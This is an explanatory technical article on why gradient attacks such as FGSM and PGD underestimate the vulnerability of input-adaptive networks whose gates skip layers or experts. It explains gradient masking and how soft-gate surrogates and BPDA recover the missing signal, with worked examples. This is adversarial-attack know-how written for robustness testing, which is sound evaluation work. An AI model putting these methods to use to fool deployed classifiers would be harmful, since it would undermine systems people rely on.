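# Why gradient attacks fail on neural networks that choose their computation per input

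## Background: gradient attacks, adaptive networks and gradient masking

An input-adaptive network is a neural network that runs different parts for different inputs. For example, it may use half of its layers for an easy photograph and all of them for a hard one. Researchers test its resistance to tampering as they would for any other network, by searching for small changes to the input that make the output wrong. The search usually follows the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error grows as each pixel changes. The gradient describes only the computation that ran, but a small change to the input may alter which parts of an input-adaptive network run. The search can therefore miss harmful changes, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the network is safe.

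### How a gradient attack works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but that the model gets wrong. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start from a clean image that the classifier labels correctly and look for a visually indistinguishable image that it labels incorrectly. Classifiers get adversarial examples wrong far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) repeats the standard example, in which a calculated perturbation makes a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

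The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker may change the input. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ rule, no pixel may change by more than ε. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical budget is 0.031, or 8 of 256 brightness levels. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, distinguish white-box attackers, who have the network's parameters, from black-box attackers, who have only partial information about its inner workings. The white-box setting is the stricter test, since a white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack.

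For the white-box attacker the task is an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where x is the input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the perturbation and S the set of perturbations within the budget. L is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, also yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, for about the price of one extra pass through the network.

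The cheapest way to use that gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. It assumes that networks behave almost linearly near an input, so that thousands of small changes add up to a large effect. One network in the paper that introduced the method misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

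A single long step is crude, because the gradient at the starting point may be a bad guide to the loss at the far end of the step. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left( x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)) \right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point within it. For the ℓ∞ rule, the projection clips each pixel. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level per step and took just enough steps to reach the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update but runs several times, each time starting from a random point within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open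 Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

Trust in PGD is based on experiments by Mądry and colleagues, who started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image they tested and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that the loss might have isolated, much higher peaks that such attacks cannot find. Their networks ran the same layers for every input, so the loss varied without jumps as the input changed, and the experiments provide no evidence about networks whose loss jumps.

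Several other attacks recur in tests of input-adaptive networks. The C&W attack, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), does not fix a budget at all. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where f drops to zero or below exactly when the network outputs the label that the attacker wants, and a binary search finds a suitable weight c. A transfer attack computes its perturbation on a surrogate model, a substitute network, and then tries the result on the real target. This often works, because different networks tend to fail on the same adversarial examples. Gradient-free attacks use only the target's outputs. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a slope from the outputs on randomly shifted copies of the input, while the Square Attack alters randomly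 placed square patches and keeps the alterations that raise the loss. Their value here is as a cross-check: *REGroup* (2020), which proposes a defence, runs SPSA to rule out the possibility that the defence merely spoils gradients.

AutoAttack combines several of these attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) put together two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the white-box attack FAB, and the Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image. They wanted a test that needs no tuning, because badly tuned attacks had made many defences look stronger than they were. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Their figure was lower than the published one in all but two cases, and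 lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on a network's true robustness, since an attack that nobody has tried could lower it.

PGD can fail simply because a classifier's raw class scores are too large. In one of Croce and Hein's examples, a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, produced such large scores that rounding made the gradient zero for almost every pixel, and PGD failed. Croce and Hein divided all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, and the attack began to work.

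### Networks that adapt their computation

Most networks are static, meaning that every input goes through the same operations once training ends. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) surveys the alternatives and puts efficiency first among their advantages. A network that can skip some operations uses less computation on inputs that are easy to recognise, or on image regions that carry little information.

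Two terms cover all of these designs. A computation unit is any part that the network can run or skip, such as a layer, a neuron or a convolution (a small filter) at one location. A gate is the function that decides, from the input, whether a unit runs (1) or not (0). Layer skipping shows the arrangement most plainly. In the version that Han and colleagues describe, layer ℓ receives a feature $x^\ell$, the intermediate result so far, and passes on

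$$x^{\ell+1} = G(x^\ell) \cdot F(x^\ell) + x^\ell$$

where F is the layer's computation and G its gate. If the gate is 0, the feature goes on unchanged and the network saves the cost of F. SkipNet and Conv-AIG, two well-known networks of this type, attach a small gating module to an otherwise ordinary image classifier.

The other designs differ in what they skip:

- Sparse convolution runs its filters only at some locations, either at the pixels that a predicted mask marks as worth processing or, for three-dimensional scans, at the small cubes of space (voxels) that contain points.
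- An early-exit network has several classifiers along its depth and stops at the first one whose answer passes a test, commonly a confidence threshold.
- A top-k network keeps the k strongest neurons in a layer and sets the others to zero.
- A mixture of experts holds several sub-networks side by side, and a router selects a few of them for each input.
- A neural differential equation replaces the stack of layers with an equation for how the feature changes over time, and an adaptive solver picks the number and size of its steps for each input.

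Mixtures of experts can have soft or hard gates. As Han and colleagues explain, the older soft mixtures run every expert and weight the results, which saves no computation. Hard gates save computation by setting most of the weights to exactly zero, so the network can skip the corresponding experts.

Engineers built most of these networks to save computation, so any resistance those networks have to gradient attacks is an unplanned by-product. Exceptions include k-winners-take-all, a top-k design that its inventors proposed as a defence. Tao, Duan and colleagues (2022) note in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* that earlier work on attacking adaptive networks tried to slow them down by perturbing the input until more units ran, and did not account for how the changing architecture affected the attack itself.

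### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when harmful inputs exist within the attack's budget but the network's gradients do not lead the attack to them. The network then does better on a test but is as vulnerable as before. If an attack fails because no such inputs exist, the network is robust.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One such defence replaces a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored example. Goodfellow and Papernot give a simpler example. They imagine a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image shifts those percentages a little, so an attacker can see which changes bring the image closer to being misclassified. If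 the same classifier reports only "airplane", tiny changes have no visible effect and the attacker has no gradient to follow, but every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it.

Papernot and colleagues also showed how to get around the missing gradient. Their attacker sends inputs to the target, trains a substitute on the labels that come back, and computes FGSM perturbations on the substitute. They tried this on networks that they had trained on adversarial examples. For a network trained with a budget of 0.15 and attacked with 0.3, direct FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of inputs and the substitute attack on 38.54%. Testers now treat it as a warning sign when an attacker who knows less about the network does better. With a training budget of 0.3, direct and substitute attacks of the same size succeeded on 0.91% and 1.31% of inputs, so this training had apparently corrected errors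 instead of hiding them. A follow-up paper, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), concluded that a transfer attack defeats a defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place.

Masking can also arise by accident. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and in 2017 the way to do this at scale with little computation was to generate those examples with a single gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a network trained this way can reach a low loss either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so sharply curved near each training image that one-step attacks produce weak perturbations. They found this curvature in Inception v3, a large image classifier that Google researchers had trained with one-step examples. One-step perturbations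 computed on the network itself caused errors on 26.6% of test images, while perturbations of the same size computed on an undefended network caused errors on 36.3%.

That network's gradients were larger on average than those of the ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), but they were a poor guide for attacks. The cosine similarity between the one-step perturbation and a more careful multi-step one fell from 0.13 to 0.02. A gradient can therefore be large and exact but still useless to an attacker. Goodfellow's later definition of gradient masking, in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), covers this case because it includes gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the designer intended this. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree that can be measured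 and compared across networks.

The best-known demonstration is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for robustness against white-box attackers, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for masking that follows necessarily from the way a defence is built. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model set in its own paper. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and their claims survived. The stronger of them, from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

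Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three types. Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, usually because the defence contains an operation without a usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of on-off values. On a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change in brightness either flips a value or has no effect. The designers' attack left such a network with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth function when they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80% accuracy, but their attack reduced this to 30%, well below what Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieved without any encoding.

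Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, which makes any single gradient unreliable. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack. An attack that optimised over the whole distribution of random choices reduced this to 0%. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence chains many rounds of computation, because the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large as it passes back through them. PixelDefend used a generative model to clean up each image before classification. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 46%, but a later attack reduced this to 9%. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, a similar defence tested on handwritten digits, where the attack worked on 45% of inputs.

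In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion without relying on any particular attack. The CLEVER score estimates the minimum size of perturbation needed to fool a network. They computed it for an ImageNet classifier with and without two steps that shatter gradients (reducing colour depth and JPEG compression), using a smooth approximation to get around the shattered gradients. Both steps lowered the score somewhat.

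*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then breaks. The defence in that paper had a spiky loss surface. Switching off its randomness smoothed the surface considerably but left a significant local minimum that could trap an attack.

### Where a changing architecture fits

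Tao and colleagues place input-adaptive networks outside all three types of gradient masking. The gradients of the networks they consider look normal because they are nonzero, do not vary from run to run, and neither vanish nor explode. But a step along the gradient can switch some units off and others on, so the gradient no longer matches the units that are active after the step. Tao and colleagues call this a lagged gradient.

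Whether that makes a fourth type depends partly on how the existing types are defined. Athalye and colleagues define shattering broadly enough to include differentiable operations whose gradient does not lead to a higher loss. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 fits even the narrow definition, because it is a step function, like each value in the thermometer encoding, and its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. Tao and colleagues' remedy also supports classing the problem as shattering, since it adapts the one that Athalye and colleagues devised for shattered gradients. "Obfuscated" is an awkward label for a network that nobody built as a defence, but "gradient masking" in its broad sense applies regardless of intention.

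Missing gradients are easier to notice with a thermometer encoding than in a gated network. The entire input signal has to pass through the encoding's step functions, so an attacker who computes the gradient sees at once that there is none. In a layer-skipping network, the layers that run pass their gradients back as usual, and only the gates' contribution is missing. The attacker gets a plausible direction and often a partly successful attack, with no obvious reason to suspect that a better one exists. How much the missing part weakens the attack depends on how often a perturbation within the budget flips a gate, and on how far the output moves when it does.

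## What the gradient leaves out when a gate can change

The part that an ordinary gradient leaves out has an exact form. Take a single computation unit Φ somewhere inside a network. It receives a feature f, which depends on the network's input x, and passes on f′. Tao and colleagues write the gate as a function o(x), which they call the occupancy:

$$f' = o(x) \cdot \Phi(f)$$

An ordinary gradient treats the gate as a constant, ō, fixed at the value it has for the current input. The derivative is then

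$$\frac{\partial f'}{\partial x} = \bar{o} \cdot \frac{\partial \Phi(f)}{\partial x}$$

If the gate counts as a function of x, the product rule adds a gate term:

$$\frac{\partial f'}{\partial x} = \bar{o} \cdot \frac{\partial \Phi(f)}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial o(x)}{\partial x} \cdot \Phi(f)$$

When a unit is off, ō and the ordinary gradient through the unit are both 0, no matter how much running the unit would change the output. The gate term can still be nonzero because it contains Φ(f), the result the unit would produce. To compute the gate term, an attacker therefore has to run units that the network would skip. In a layer-skipping network, each attack step then takes as much computation as a step against the full static network.

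A skipped layer usually passes its feature on unchanged instead of producing zero. With H for the layer and F for the feature that enters it, the output is

$$F' = o \cdot H(F) + (1 - o) \cdot F$$

With the gate held constant, the derivative with respect to the input image X is

$$\frac{\partial F'}{\partial X} = \bar{o} \cdot \frac{\partial H(F)}{\partial X} + (1 - \bar{o}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial X}$$

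and treating the gate as a function adds

$$\frac{\partial o(F)}{\partial X} \cdot \big( H(F) - F \big)$$

The gate term is again the product of the rate at which the gate changes and the difference between running the unit and skipping it.

A hard gate is a step function, so its derivative is zero except at the jump. A typical gate computes a score q from the feature and runs the layer if q is positive, so the jump is at q = 0. At almost every input, the gate term is therefore zero, and the network's derivative is the same whether the gate is treated as a function of the input or as a constant. Including the gate term doesn't help the attacker until a soft gate replaces the hard one.

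The ordinary gradient is the true derivative of the network at almost every input, and it correctly describes the effect of an infinitely small change. But an attack takes steps of finite length, and a gate may switch during such a step.

### Why software follows only the branch that ran

Attackers compute these derivatives with a machine-learning library, which records each operation while the network runs and then applies the chain rule backwards through the record. *Autograd mechanics*, part of the documentation for the widely used library PyTorch, states the rule as "what you run is what you differentiate". The library makes a new record for every input, and that record does not include skipped layers.

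The same question comes up in simulation, where programs are full of if-else statements. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, write such a statement as

$$\text{ifelse}(\pi, v_1, v_0) = \pi v_1 + (1 - \pi) v_0$$

where π is the condition, 1 or 0, and v₁ and v₀ are the results of the two branches. This is the formula for a skippable layer, with π in place of the gate. If π is 0, the derivative with respect to v₁ is exactly zero, so the library loses nothing by ignoring the branch that did not run. That holds as long as the condition does not depend on the quantities that the user is differentiating with respect to. When it does depend on them, as Quera-Bofarull and colleagues point out, an infinitesimal change can switch the branch and the function is no longer smooth. Someone who attacks an input-adaptive network is always in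 this situation, since the attacker differentiates with respect to the input and the gates depend on the input.

Rewriting the program to run both branches and multiply each output by its gate value (0 or 1) does not help by itself. This puts the skipped layer into the record, but the comparison that produces the gate value still has a derivative of zero, so the gate term stays at zero.

It is less obvious that the recorded gradient is the true derivative almost everywhere. In *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) prove this for a restricted class of functions, those made of smooth (strictly, analytic) pieces whose boundaries are also defined by such functions. They also give counterexamples to several versions of the common argument that the exceptional points are too rare to matter. Programs with if-else statements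 belong to the class if their basic operations do, and Lee and colleagues know of no operation used in practice that falls outside it. The proof doesn't require the pieces to meet at the boundaries, so it covers networks with hard gates.

"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (2023) describes programs with a special branch for a single input value, where the library returns the derivative of that branch instead of the function's. Real inputs are not random numbers, so a program may receive such values more often than "almost everywhere" suggests. This is a small nuisance for an attacker, because a tiny random shift moves the input off the special value.

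*Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) uses the step function to show how a correct derivative can be useless. The derivative is 0 on both sides of the step, so it contains no information about the jump, and averaging it over many sample points still gives 0. Averaging gradients over many runs, which works against randomised defences, therefore doesn't help here. An average of ordinary gradients from slightly shifted images still has no gate term, although an average of the network's outputs over the same images would reflect the jump.

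### An attack that stops in the wrong place

A one-dimensional example shows the effect with numbers. Let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the network misclassifies the input when m is negative. Suppose that

$$m(x) = -x + o(x), \qquad o(x) = 1 \text{ if } x \geq 0.2, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The attacker starts at x = 0.3 with a perturbation budget ε of 0.2, so x can range from 0.1 to 0.5. At the start, the gate is on and the margin is −0.3 + 1 = 0.7. The ordinary gradient is −1, so the margin falls as x rises. The attack increases x to 0.5, the limit of the budget, where the margin is 0.5. The classification is still correct, so a tester would record the input as robust.

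At x = 0.1, however, the gate is off and the margin is −0.1, so the input is misclassified within the budget. The attack moved in the other direction because the gradient is −1 on both sides of the gate. The gradient from 0.3 to 0.5 would be the same if there were no gate and the margin were 1 − x everywhere, in which case the input would be robust.

Measuring the slope over a wide enough interval can detect the gate. Between 0.25 and 0.35 the average slope is −1, the same as the gradient. But between 0.15 and 0.45 the margin rises from −0.15 to 0.55, an average slope of about +2.3, which would move the attack left. *Some notes on applying computational divided differencing in optimization* (2013) draws the same distinction for programs in general. Differentiating inside an if-else block is valid except in pathological cases, but a finite difference compares f(x + s) with f(x), which may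 follow different branches.

### The change along a path

The error over a finite step has a simple formula. Let the input move in a straight line from x to x + δ, and suppose that it crosses finitely many gate boundaries on the way and that the network is smooth between them. The loss L then changes by

$$L(x + \delta) - L(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla L(x + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt + \sum_j J_j$$

where J_j is the jump at the j-th crossing, that is, the loss just after the crossing minus the loss just before it. The integral adds up the ordinary gradient along the path. In a static network with a continuous loss, the integral is the whole change.

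Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, derived a formula of this kind to explain why a lending model scored two applicants differently. The model combined neural networks with decision trees, whose output moves in steps. Their method integrates the gradient between boundaries and adds a contribution for each boundary the path crosses. Their theorem covers only boundaries at right angles to the input axes, because they also had to divide each jump among the input variables. An attacker needs only the total change in the loss, so the direction of the boundary does not matter.

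In the worked example, moving from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 0.2 to the margin through the integral and subtracts 1 through the jump, so the margin falls from 0.7 to −0.1. Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 crosses no gate and lowers the margin by 0.2. Moving right is the better choice if we count only the integral.

The formula also explains how a gate term that is zero almost everywhere can have such a large effect. Merrill and colleagues approximate a step with a series of continuous ramps, each steeper than the last. A ramp's derivative is zero except on the slope, where it forms a spike. As the ramp steepens, the spike becomes narrower and taller, but its area stays equal to the height of the step. With a hard gate, the spike has no width, so a gradient computed at any ordinary point omits it, while the change along a path that crosses the boundary includes its whole area.

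In a deep network, J_j includes all the downstream effects of the switch. When a unit turns on or off, the features that reach later layers change abruptly, which can push the scores of later gates past their thresholds. Several gates may therefore flip at a single boundary in the input space.

### Two faults that smaller steps do not cure

A hard gate hinders a gradient attack in two ways. The gradient has no term to guide the attack towards a useful gate, and the output jumps when the attack switches a gate. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) treats these as separate problems of gradient signal and forward discontinuity. Wang's defence classifies an image by its distance to a typical example of each class, and computes those examples partly from provisional labels assigned by the network. A small perturbation can switch a provisional label and shift the typical examples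 abruptly. Wang tests the defence with substitute models as well as an improved gradient, because improving the gradient does not make the output any less discontinuous.

An attack that starts at 0.3 never crosses the gate, so only the missing signal matters. The jump matters if the attack starts at 0.15, as it might with PGD's random starting points. The margin there is −0.15, so the input is already misclassified, but the gradient is −1 and the attack keeps moving right. In steps of 0.02, it passes through margins of −0.17 and −0.19, then reaches an input of 0.21, where the gate is on and the margin is 0.79. The gradient is still −1, so the attack continues to 0.5 and ends on a correctly classified input. An attack that saves its best point would return a misclassified input from this start, but saving doesn't help from 0.3, because the attack never visits a misclassified input.

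Tao and colleagues' term "lagged gradient" describes the crossing better than it describes the missing signal. In their illustration, an attack follows a downhill gradient across a jump, lands higher than it started and cannot easily get back. Their earlier paper, *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (2021), describes the same problem in networks that process three-dimensional scans. But an attack can also fail without any lag. No gate changes on the way from 0.3 to 0.5, so each gradient still fits the network after the step. The attack still lacks the gate term, which Tao and colleagues' gate-aware gradient estimates.

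Taking smaller steps does not make an attack's predictions account for the jumps, although it is the usual remedy for a misleading gradient and generally helps in a continuous network. As the steps shrink, the sum of the predicted changes approaches the integral in the path formula, but it still omits the jumps because each prediction uses a gradient without a gate term. An attack on the worked example ends at 0.5 whether it takes one step of 0.2 or a thousand steps of 0.0002. Crossing the boundary at 0.2 changes the margin by 1, however short the step is.

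One advantage of small steps is that an attack can check the loss after each one, locate a harmful gate crossing and go back. It still cannot find a gate in a direction the gradient does not point it toward.

Random restarts are less promising for images, which have far more dimensions than the example. In the example, a quarter of the permitted interval lies below 0.2, so 20 random starts would almost certainly include a misclassified point. Suppose instead that a gate depends on the average of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image and switches off when that average falls by 0.1. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can switch it off by lowering every value by 0.1. A random start shifts each value independently by between −0.2 and 0.2, so the shifts nearly cancel and the average typically moves by about 0.002. Random starts would therefore practically never switch the gate off.

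### Why ReLU and max-pooling are different

Static networks contain switches too. The most common activation function, ReLU, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is a gated unit, o(z) · z, where the gate o(z) is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Max-pooling outputs the largest of several neighbouring values, so a small change to the image can alter which neighbour supplies the output.

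Neither ReLU nor max-pooling produces a jump. ReLU switches at z = 0, where running the unit also gives 0, so the spike in the gate's derivative is multiplied by zero. Max-pooling switches from one neighbour to another when their values are equal. In general, a switch is continuous if both branches give the same result at the boundary. A skippable layer doesn't guarantee this, because its gate compares a separate score with a threshold, and the layer's effect on the feature can be any size when the score is at that threshold.

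A continuous switch still changes the slope, so a gradient from one side can mislead an attack on the other. If the slope changes by K at the switch, this adds an error of at most K · s to the prediction for a step of length s, and halving the step halves that limit. A jump of height J, by contrast, leaves an error of J at any step length. Tao and colleagues conclude that misleading gradients are not a serious problem in continuous networks.

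That is too optimistic as a general rule. A continuous ramp narrower than the attack's steps has practically the same effect as a jump, and an attack that starts on the flat part beside the ramp gets no gradient signal from it. Wang similarly observes that replacing a hard choice between labels with a very steep smooth function makes the network differentiable everywhere, but gradient attacks do just as badly. The important question for an attack is whether the output changes gradually over the length of one step.

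### When a jump is large and when it is small

The size of a jump depends on what replaces the unit that stops running. The table gives the change in the unit's own output when the gate switches.

| Unit | What changes at the switch | Jump in the unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | a value of zero becomes zero | none |
| Max-pooling | one of two equal values replaces the other | none |
| Skippable residual block | the block's correction disappears | the correction |
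| Sparse convolution on an image | the result at one location becomes zero | the whole result at that location |
| Mixture of experts | one expert replaces another | the weighted difference between the two experts |

A residual block adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum, so H(F) = F + R(F), where R is the correction. The difference H(F) − F in the gate term is therefore R(F). In a deep network, a single correction may be a small part of the total. The version of SkipNet that Tao and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10 has 53 skippable layers. Training is another reason to expect small jumps, because it rewards such a network for skipping a layer where the skip does little harm. But the network is trained on natural images, and an adversarial perturbation can move the features away from those that natural images produce.

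Sparse convolution on images removes more at each location, because it sets the result of a skipped convolution to zero. That result includes the filter's constant offset, so the output can jump even where all the surrounding features are zero. But a single location is a small part of an image.

In a mixture of experts, the router runs the k experts with the highest scores. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) notes that this can make the network's output discontinuous even if every expert is continuous. The output can jump when two experts tie for kth place and one replaces the other. If the router weights experts by their scores, both have the same weight w at the tie, and the jump is w times the difference between their outputs. The jump is therefore large when the two experts are specialists that respond very differently to the input.

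A large jump is irrelevant if no permitted perturbation reaches it. In a mixture of experts, the distance to a jump depends on the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th highest scores, which *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls the routing margin. A perturbation that doesn't change the choice of experts for one input can change it for another with a smaller margin. If a perturbation moves every score by less than half the margin, the selection cannot change. If that holds for every router and every perturbation within the budget, the jumps in the path formula are all zero and the ordinary gradient works as well as it does in a static network.

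*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that inputs exactly on a boundary are infinitely rare. Tiny perturbations can still switch the experts for inputs close to a boundary. The paper also models random perturbation as an endless drift and shows that the drifting input almost surely hits a boundary, and that the first one it hits almost surely involves a tie between only two experts. Jumps should therefore mostly come one at a time. The result does not establish how many jumps lie within a given budget, because it relies on endless drift, while an attack has to stop at ε.

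Changing the height of the jump in the worked example shows how much it takes to mislead a test. Let the gate contribute J instead of 1, and add a constant so that the margin at 0.3 is still 0.7:

$$m(x) = 1 - J - x + J \cdot o(x)$$

The ordinary attack ends at x = 0.5 with a margin of 0.5, whatever J is. On the other side of the gate, the margin is lowest just below x = 0.2, where it approaches 0.8 − J. If J is below 0.3, the attack finds the lowest margin in the budget and the gate does no harm. If J is between 0.3 and 0.8, the attack misses points with lower margins, but none of them is misclassified, so the tester is still right to call the network robust. The attack misses a misclassified input only when J exceeds 0.8.

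## Soft gates and surrogate models: how an attack recovers the missing signal

To include the gate term, an attacker has to replace a derivative that is zero almost everywhere with a useful approximation. The standard technique is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues developed for defences with shattered gradients. Suppose one layer of a network, $f^i$, has no usable derivative. The attacker finds a differentiable function $g$ whose output is close to that of $f^i$, uses the real layer in the forward pass, and uses the derivative of $g$ in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues note in a footnote that BPDA can also give a more useful gradient for a network that is already differentiable. This applies to a gated network, where backpropagation returns a plausible gradient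 that omits the gate term.

The choice of g depends on the layer. For a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, the simplest choice is the identity function, because the cleaned image looks much like the original. Athalye and colleagues used the identity against JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. *Keep It Real* (2025), which attacks defences based on image compression, tries both the identity and a network trained to imitate the compression. *DIGN* (November 2026) still uses BPDA to test a defence that adds noise and filters the result. It treats the filter as the identity on the backward pass.

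The method was developed for gates, although the identity is a less obvious substitute for a gate, which turns a score of 7 into 1 and a score of −7 into 0. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) wanted to train a network whose gates switch off most of its hidden units for any given input. One of their methods, which they credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call the straight-through estimator, backpropagates through the hard threshold as if it were the identity. The estimator is biased, and Bengio and colleagues note that it has the right sign for a single layer of gates but not necessarily for several. It still gave the lowest test error of the methods they compared in a small experiment on handwritten digits.

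FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient component, so an attack can tolerate some bias in the gradient estimate. But the attacker adds the gate term to the ordinary gradient, and the size of the gate term can determine the sign of the sum. In the previous section's worked example, the margin is m(x) = −x + o(x), the gate opens at x = 0.2, and the attack starts at 0.3. If the gate's score is q = x − 0.2, the straight-through estimator gives a gate term of 1, which cancels the ordinary gradient of −1, and the attack does not move. If the score is q = 2(x − 0.2) instead, the gate opens at the same inputs, but the gate term is 2 and the attack moves left, towards the misclassified inputs. The estimate therefore depends on the scale of the gate's score, even though that scale does not affect the network's output.

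### The gate-aware gradient

Tao and colleagues make this scale an explicit setting. They replace the gate's sign function with a sigmoid,

$$\hat{o} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\lambda q)}$$

where λ controls the slope. The soft gate ô is close to 0 for very negative scores, close to 1 for very positive ones, and exactly 0.5 at the threshold. Its derivative with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{o}}{\partial q} = \lambda \, \hat{o} \, (1 - \hat{o})$$

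which is largest at the threshold, where it equals λ/4. Substituting this derivative into the gate term gives the gate-aware gradient. The rest of the formula stays the same.

Other kinds of gate need other soft functions, and Tao and colleagues use a product of sigmoids for three-dimensional scans. They give three criteria for choosing one:

- Its output should be close to that of the hard gate for most inputs, so that it can stand in for the gate in both the forward and the backward pass.
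- Its gradient should change markedly near the point where the hard gate switches.
- Its gradient should be smooth and of reasonable size, so that it neither vanishes nor explodes.

These criteria conflict. A steep sigmoid imitates the hard gate well, but its gradient is very large at the threshold and almost zero elsewhere. A shallow one gives a usable gradient over a wide range of scores but imitates the gate poorly.

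We can also interpret 1/λ as the scale of random noise added to the gate's score before the threshold applies. Averaged over this noise, the hard gate becomes a smooth function of the score. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, that function is exactly the sigmoid above. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) makes the general point that a smooth substitute for a threshold approximates the true gradient of a noisy network. The gate-aware gradient thus estimates what would happen if the scores varied by roughly 1/λ, and a gate whose score is many times further than that from its threshold contributes almost nothing.

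### The worked example with a soft gate

With λ = 10, the soft gate at x = 0.3 equals 0.73, and its derivative is 10 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 1.97. Adding the ordinary gradient of −1 gives about +0.97. The smoothed network's margin therefore rises with x, so the attack lowers x. The total gradient stays positive down to x = 0.1, the limit of the budget, where the real gate is off, the real margin is −0.1 and the network misclassifies the input.

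With λ = 100, the derivative at 0.3 is about 0.005, so the total is −0.995 and the attack moves right to 0.5 as if the gate did not exist. The gate would be off in 27% of noisy runs with λ = 10, but in only 0.005% with λ = 100. The table gives two more values.

| λ | Gate term at x = 0.3 | Total gradient | Where the attack ends | Network's answer there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.5 | correct |
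| 10 | 1.97 | +0.97 | 0.1 | wrong |
| 30 | 1.36 | +0.36 | 0.1 | wrong |
| 100 | 0.005 | −0.995 | 0.5 | correct |

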